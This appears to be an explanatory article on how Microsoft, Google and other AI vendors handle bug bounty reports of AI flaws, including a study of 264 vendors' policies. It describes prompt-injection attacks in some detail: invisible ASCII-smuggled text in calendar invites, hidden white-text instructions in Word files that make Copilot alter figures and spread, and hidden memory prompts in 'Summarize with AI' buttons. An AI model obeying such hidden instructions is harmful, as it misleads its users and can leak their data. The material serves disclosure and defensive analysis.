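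Microsoft paid Rubrik $48,000 for a sandbox escape that had a much clearer victim. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how an outsider could read Copilot's answers in someone else's chat and decide what to ask next.

| Russell's finding | Relevant rule | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot reveals its system prompt | Microsoft does not treat this as a vulnerability | The rule |
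| A user uploads a banned file as text | Input validation flaws qualify if they are severe enough | Judgment about what the ban protects |
| A user runs commands in the sandbox | The flaw must affect customers' security | Judgment about what the commands make possible |

### Invisible text in Copilot and Gemini

Two years earlier, Rehberger had run into the same requirement to show a victim. The technique he reported, ASCII smuggling, uses special characters that correspond to ordinary letters but don't appear on most screens. A language model can still read and write them, so a message can contain text that the person looking at it doesn't see.

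According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Rehberger told Microsoft on 17 January 2024 that Copilot was vulnerable to this technique. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that the flaw would be more serious as part of a longer attack, but got no answer. On 10 February, he submitted a new report showing a complete attack that stole sales data. Microsoft opened a case three days later and eventually fixed the flaw.

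In 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail tested Gemini with invisible text. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which he published under the name vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose visible title was "Meeting". Gemini also read the hidden part of the title and told the recipient that the meeting was optional. Markopoulos could replace the description, the meeting link and the organizer's identity in the same way. The recipient didn't have to accept the invitation for this to work.

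FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" response, according to Cyber Security News. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that, according to FireTail, Google's reason was that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means tricking a person rather than breaking into a system.

Google's 2023 criteria still applied at the time. The invitation fully met one of their conditions, since the victim could not see the injected text. However, it did not change the victim's account, and it only arguably fell under the rule on decisions that affect a victim. Someone who skips a meeting because Gemini calls it optional has been affected, but Gemini didn't make the decision to skip it. Google could reasonably have accepted or declined the report.

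Markopoulos's report might not have qualified under the AI reward program that began less than three weeks later. The program's phishing category requires the attacker to insert code into a Google page, which he did not do. He might have had a better argument under the context manipulation category, because the false details stay on the victim's calendar and Gemini may repeat them whenever it reads the event. Google would still have had to decide whether one misleading invitation counted as persistent tampering with the victim's AI environment.

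Earlier that year, Google had rushed to strengthen Gemini against calendar invitations that made it open a window and turn on a boiler. Markopoulos hid his text better, but the calendar demonstration on his page only shows Gemini giving the recipient false information, without any data leaving the account. He also warned, in a passage quoted by Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*, that a hidden command in an email could make an assistant search the inbox for sensitive items and send out contact details. That would be data exfiltration, which Google pays for. Demonstrating a working theft would have made it much harder for Google to call the problem social engineering, just as it changed Microsoft's mind about Rehberger's report.

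Microsoft and Google declined these reports for different reasons. Microsoft declined Russell's because it saw no victim. Some skeptics dismissed his findings as a general weakness of language models, and Microsoft's bounty rules can also exclude a report on that ground. Google left users to deal with the risk of a misleading invitation.

### No victim except the reporter

A bounty program is supposed to protect customers, so it makes sense to ask which customer a flaw would hurt. The requirement also spares Microsoft from assessing every odd thing that users can make Copilot do in their own chats, including many that the product allows on purpose. A researcher can usually show that a flaw affects someone else by using a second account as the victim.

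Attacks often have several steps, and the person who finds one may not find the rest. Rehberger needed 24 days to turn a report that Microsoft had closed into one that it would investigate. Someone with less skill or patience might have given up after the first refusal, leaving Microsoft with a weakness it had been told about but had not pursued.

Microsoft's rules make this harder by forbidding researchers to use a vulnerability beyond an initial proof of concept. A cautious researcher might therefore stop at the first step and lose the bounty because she hasn't shown the whole attack. She can reduce the risk by using only her own accounts and invented data, but some attacks depend on how real organizations set up their systems.

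Microsoft could keep reports of first steps on file instead of paying in full for each one, and share the award with the original finder if someone later uses one in an attack. This would work well for Russell's file bypass but poorly for the system prompt finding, because almost any later attack on Copilot could be said to have benefited from knowing the prompt.

### A known or general weakness

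Both companies can decline a report of a flaw they already know about, even if the attack has a victim and works every time. Microsoft can also apply this rule to a whole category of flaws.

A case from 2026 shows why a company might want such a rule. Microsoft did not dismiss the report but struggled to fix the problem. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that a victim's Copilot might use as a source for a new report. In his demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in the draft. It also copied the hidden instructions into the new file, which could then corrupt other reports. The attack spread only when someone asked Copilot to draft or edit a document with an infected file among its sources.

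Microsoft confirmed the behavior on 31 March and then tried two defenses. It blocked Måløy's original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy changed the instructions and got the full attack to work on GPT-5.6 the next day. The same kind of attack still worked on 28 July, when he published his findings, 144 days after reporting them.

If Microsoft paid for each new wording, Måløy or anyone who reworded his instructions could have earned several awards for one weakness. Google raised this duplicate problem about jailbreaks, but it also applies to this attack, which has an obvious victim. Paying the first reporter and declining the variations is a sensible response.

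Declining the whole category is harder to defend. Microsoft already knew that models confuse text with instructions, but that doesn't help the manager who sends out a report with halved figures. A general weakness can also lead to specific flaws that engineers can fix. Måløy found that Word removes color and font size before passing a document to the model, so the model can't tell white text on a white background from any other text. Microsoft could leave out text that a human reader can't see. An attacker could still put instructions in plain view and hope that nobody reads that far, but the attack would be easier to notice.

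Rehberger points out in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that Microsoft 365 Copilot meets two of Willison's three conditions for data theft by default. A report of a new way to send the data out, the third condition, is therefore also useful to Microsoft, even if the injection behind it is already known.

It is unclear whether Måløy received a bounty. The Hacker News found no entry for the flaw in the public vulnerability catalogs and no separate Microsoft advisory. The flaw's rating on Microsoft's severity scale would depend on whether changing the figures in a draft counts only as influencing Copilot's output or as a privileged action on the victim's behalf. If it counts only as influencing output, the flaw would have no severity, although the attack could leave a company with false figures in its accounts.

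### A risk left to the user

TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* interprets Google's answer to FireTail as leaving responsibility with the end user. A reasonable argument for this position is that anyone can send an invitation with a plain-text lie about who is organizing a meeting, and no filter can fully protect people from such lies. If Google paid for every way of putting a false statement into a calendar, it would receive an enormous number of reports and could fix few of the problems they described.

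But the recipient can check a lie that she can see. With invisible text, the calendar entry looks normal and the false details come from Gemini, which she has reason to trust more than a stranger's email. She could catch them by comparing Gemini's answer with the entry, but she presumably asked Gemini so that she wouldn't have to read the calendar. According to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*, FireTail's chief executive objected more simply that removing opportunities for social engineering does make users safer.

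A partial fix was also available. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked the attack by cleaning the input, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Ordinary software can remove the characters before the text reaches a model, so this defense doesn't depend on how the model responds. It needs a few exceptions, because some flag emojis use the same characters. FireTail has a commercial interest, since it developed a way to detect such attacks in companies' logs.

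Filtering one set of characters won't stop every form of hidden text. In a follow-up test, FireTail (2026) hid instructions inside an emoji. The method worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant. DeepSeek had been vulnerable to the earlier method, which suggests that resistance to one kind of hidden text is a poor predictor of resistance to another.

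Microsoft has taken misleading output more seriously in practice than its severity scale suggests. It found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons that, when clicked, gave the user's assistant hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft collected more than 50 such prompts from 14 industries and warned that users could receive biased advice on health, finance or security without knowing it. Although users had clicked the buttons themselves, Microsoft added defenses to Copilot.

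Microsoft's bounty also has a narrower user-responsibility rule, which excludes vulnerabilities that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". This is a better test than whether the attack involves social engineering, because it measures how much the victim has to do. Google could not have used this rule to decline FireTail's report, since asking Gemini about the day's meetings is neither extensive nor unlikely.

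## How 264 AI vendors treat the same behaviors

Most AI companies with a written rule on jailbreaks exclude them, as Google and Microsoft do, but few companies have such a rule. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a title that quotes Google's abuse rules, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them.

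### How the study worked

The three researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, chose vendors from nine product categories defined by Gartner, a technology research firm, including model providers, coding assistants, chatbot platforms and data science tools. They checked at least three sources before concluding that a vendor had no channel for reporting flaws. They found no channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. The other 168 had a policy or at least an email address for security reports.

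The researchers then searched the policies for AI terms and recorded which AI flaws each vendor accepted or excluded, the reasons it gave and how it set rewards. They also traced changes in the policies since 2018. They compared the policies with 260 academic papers from four security conferences and with 320 incidents involving these vendors from the AI Incident Database, which collects mainly press reports of harm.

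About 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies, or about 29% of the 168 that had some kind of reporting channel. The sample excludes companies that only add a chatbot to an existing website. A preliminary check suggested that those companies hadn't addressed AI flaws.

### Three policies out of 11

The percentages for particular flaws have much smaller denominators. Each is the share of policies mentioning a flaw that accept reports of it:

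| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Three of the 264 vendors accepted jailbreaks. They make up about 1% of the sample but 27% of the vendors that took a position on jailbreaks, a share that would have risen to 33% if one more vendor had accepted them. Most of the others did not address jailbreaks, which does not mean they would refuse reports of them. For example, the policy of Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

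Vendors that accept a report don't necessarily pay for it. Only 33 bounty programs published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty paid the same rates as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

The categories also overlap. One vendor might classify a script for defrauding pensioners as harmful output and accept the report, while another might call it a jailbreak and reject it. Some of the difference between 45% and 27% may come from vendors' wording. The high acceptance of data access flaws is easier to interpret because those policies specify the damage but not the method. A jailbreak that exposed another customer's files could qualify under such a policy even if the vendor excluded jailbreaks by name.

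Vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws differed somewhat from Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that vendors most often said a flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight times), followed by expected model behavior (seven), poor reproducibility (five), low risk (four) and the impossibility of a patch (two). Duplicates were not among the main reasons. A researcher can sometimes overcome the most common objection by demonstrating more harm, as Rehberger did when he resubmitted his invisible-text attack to Microsoft, but that wouldn't answer a vendor that says it can't fix the flaw.

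### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles, which they divided further:

| Profile | Vendors | How they handle AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Nine actively encourage reports, 29 add AI to their existing rules, and eight offer a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | Their policies do not address AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | Seven reject AI reports, and 96 have no reporting channel at all |

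The "restrictive" label is misleading for most of the vendors in that group, because a company with no contact address for ordinary security bugs hasn't necessarily made any decision about AI. The silent group is also mixed. It includes 49 vendors that use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, where researchers can select an AI category when they file a report but can't tell in advance whether the vendor will accept it.

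Google and Microsoft are among the nine vendors classed as active supporters. These vendors tend to explain which AI flaws qualify, give examples and publish ways of judging severity. The label reflects the help they give researchers more than the range of flaws they reward. Judged on jailbreaks alone, Google would fit better among the eight vendors with an unpaid reporting channel.

One passage in the study follows a quotation from Google's abuse rules with a statement that universal jailbreaks are the focus of "this bug bounty program", which could wrongly suggest that both came from Google. The second statement fits Anthropic's jailbreak bounty and contradicts Google's published exclusions.

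### How the policies changed

The researchers counted 205 AI-related policy changes across 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. More than 57% concerned which products or flaws were eligible. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI systems. The software company Asana began accepting prompt injection reports in 2020, three years before Google or Microsoft published detailed rules for AI.

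Microsoft made more AI-related changes than any other vendor, mostly to its rewards and how it evaluated reports. In 2023, Microsoft and Google were also the first to state that model extraction was in scope, although researchers had published the first such attack in 2016. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors could have acted sooner. Vendors responded faster to prompt injection and jailbreaks, which became widely known after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

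The study's policy data end just before Microsoft revised its Copilot awards in September 2025 and Google launched its dedicated AI program that October. Its account of the two companies' rewards is therefore out of date, but they still exclude jailbreaks, as the study reports.

OpenAI's policy has changed more. The study quotes OpenAI's argument that model safety problems don't suit a bounty because they are not separate flaws that a company can fix directly. But the safety bounty it launched in March 2026 pays for some risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, though not for jailbreaks. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

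### What the recorded incidents show

Vendors' policies concentrate on technical flaws, but many public incidents involve the output of AI systems. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 26% of the incidents in the study, and misinformation for 15%. Yet only one of the seven policies that mentioned hallucination accepted reports of it. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft emphasized model theft and adversarial examples, but the related categories made up less than 10% of incidents.

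Piao and colleagues conclude that most public incidents concern content safety, but their figures support a weaker claim. They put toxic and false or misleading content at 47% of incidents, which is less than half, and the two broader categories quoted above add up to only 41%. The incidents they match with the technical flaws in vendors' policies make up 29%, and privacy breaches another 11%.

That 40% probably overstates how well the policies cover real incidents. It includes failures caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness, and a bounty would not normally pay for showing that a model performs poorly. A mismatch remains, but it is smaller than the study's conclusion suggests.

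The way people record incidents also contributes to it. The database depends heavily on media coverage and public submissions, so it can miss a security flaw that a company fixes quietly. A successful bounty report also prevents an incident that would have been evidence of the need for the bounty. If security bounties work well, content problems will make up a larger share of the remaining incidents.

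A count of incidents is also a poor measure of their severity. One theft of a company's email could do more damage than 50 embarrassing chatbot answers, but less than one answer that persuades someone to take a fatal dose.

Even when content causes serious harm, a bounty may be the wrong remedy. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, paying for the report would tell the developer little, because it already knows that its model makes things up. Discrimination can be hard to see in any single answer. To show that a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women, someone would have to compare many requests that differ only in the person's gender. The travel company Skyscanner gives researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias. A company could pay for a large comparison, but a contract or grant might suit that work better than a prize for the first report.

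The case for paying is stronger when a report contains something the company doesn't know and would struggle to find, such as Clara's prompt for chemical weapon instructions. The study groups incidents by type of harm, so readers can't tell from its figures how many began with a jailbreak or how many a jailbreak bounty would have prevented.

Piao and colleagues want every vendor to publish at least an email address for reports, and the industry to agree on clearer rules about which bugs earn money. They do not recommend bounties for all harmful content. For abuse and hallucinations, they recommend monitoring. A company would block abusive users, withdraw a feature if the abuse became intolerable, and share data so outside researchers could study the harm.

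### One form for every kind of flaw

The 2026 proposal *FLARE-AI* would widen reporting without requiring anyone to widen a bounty. It draws on a review of 12 existing or proposed reporting systems, including Google's, and consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations. The developers consulted included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Microsoft. The resulting open-source form accepts reports of any AI flaw, whether or not it involves an attacker or has already hurt someone.

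The form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

The form requires only six fields, including the affected system, a description of the flaw and its impact. A reporter can fill in up to 30, compared with 10 to 12 on Google's form and 53 on one run by MITRE, a US research organization. The optional fields include steps for reproducing the flaw, supporting files and plans for publication. The form also has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society, since slightly misleading political answers, for example, might do little harm to each reader but a lot of harm to an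 election.

Reporters can download the report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. If Clara's prompt worked on several companies' models, she could notify them all with one submission. The report is in a standard format that software can read, so recipients could import it into their own tracking systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes similar coordination centers, where organizations would subscribe to reports on particular subjects. Meta, for instance, could automatically receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models.

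This reduces how often a researcher has to describe the same flaw on several companies' forms, but it doesn't settle when two people's jailbreaks count as the same. An easier form could also bring in more near-identical reports. Security researchers who tried early versions suggested software that detects reports with similar meanings. Such software might group the retired car thief's prompts about hot-wiring a car and picking a lock, even if safety training would block only one of them. Grouping them wrongly would matter less than in a bounty, because no one would lose a reward. Repeated reports could also help a company see how common a problem is.

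The form makes reproduction easier by asking for details that many others omit. Developers told the team that they need to know the model and version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. An optional session identifier can help staff find the original conversation in their logs. Reporters can also include statistics, so Clara could state that her prompt worked in 90 of 100 attempts. A handful of failures in a row would then suggest to staff that they were testing something different. If a prompt worked only once in 100 attempts, staff would still need to run it many times or rely on the logs.

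Sending reports more widely is risky because a working prompt for weapon instructions becomes more dangerous with every person who can read it. To limit this risk, the design lets reporters choose the recipients, stores nothing centrally by default, and gives public databases less technical detail than developers. These limits depend on each recipient protecting what it receives.

Security researchers tested prototypes by filing reports of real flaws they had already found, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. *FLARE-AI* leaves for future research whether the system increases the number of reports or helps companies handle them faster. The system would give skilled jailbreakers an easier way to report their findings, but it would not pay them.
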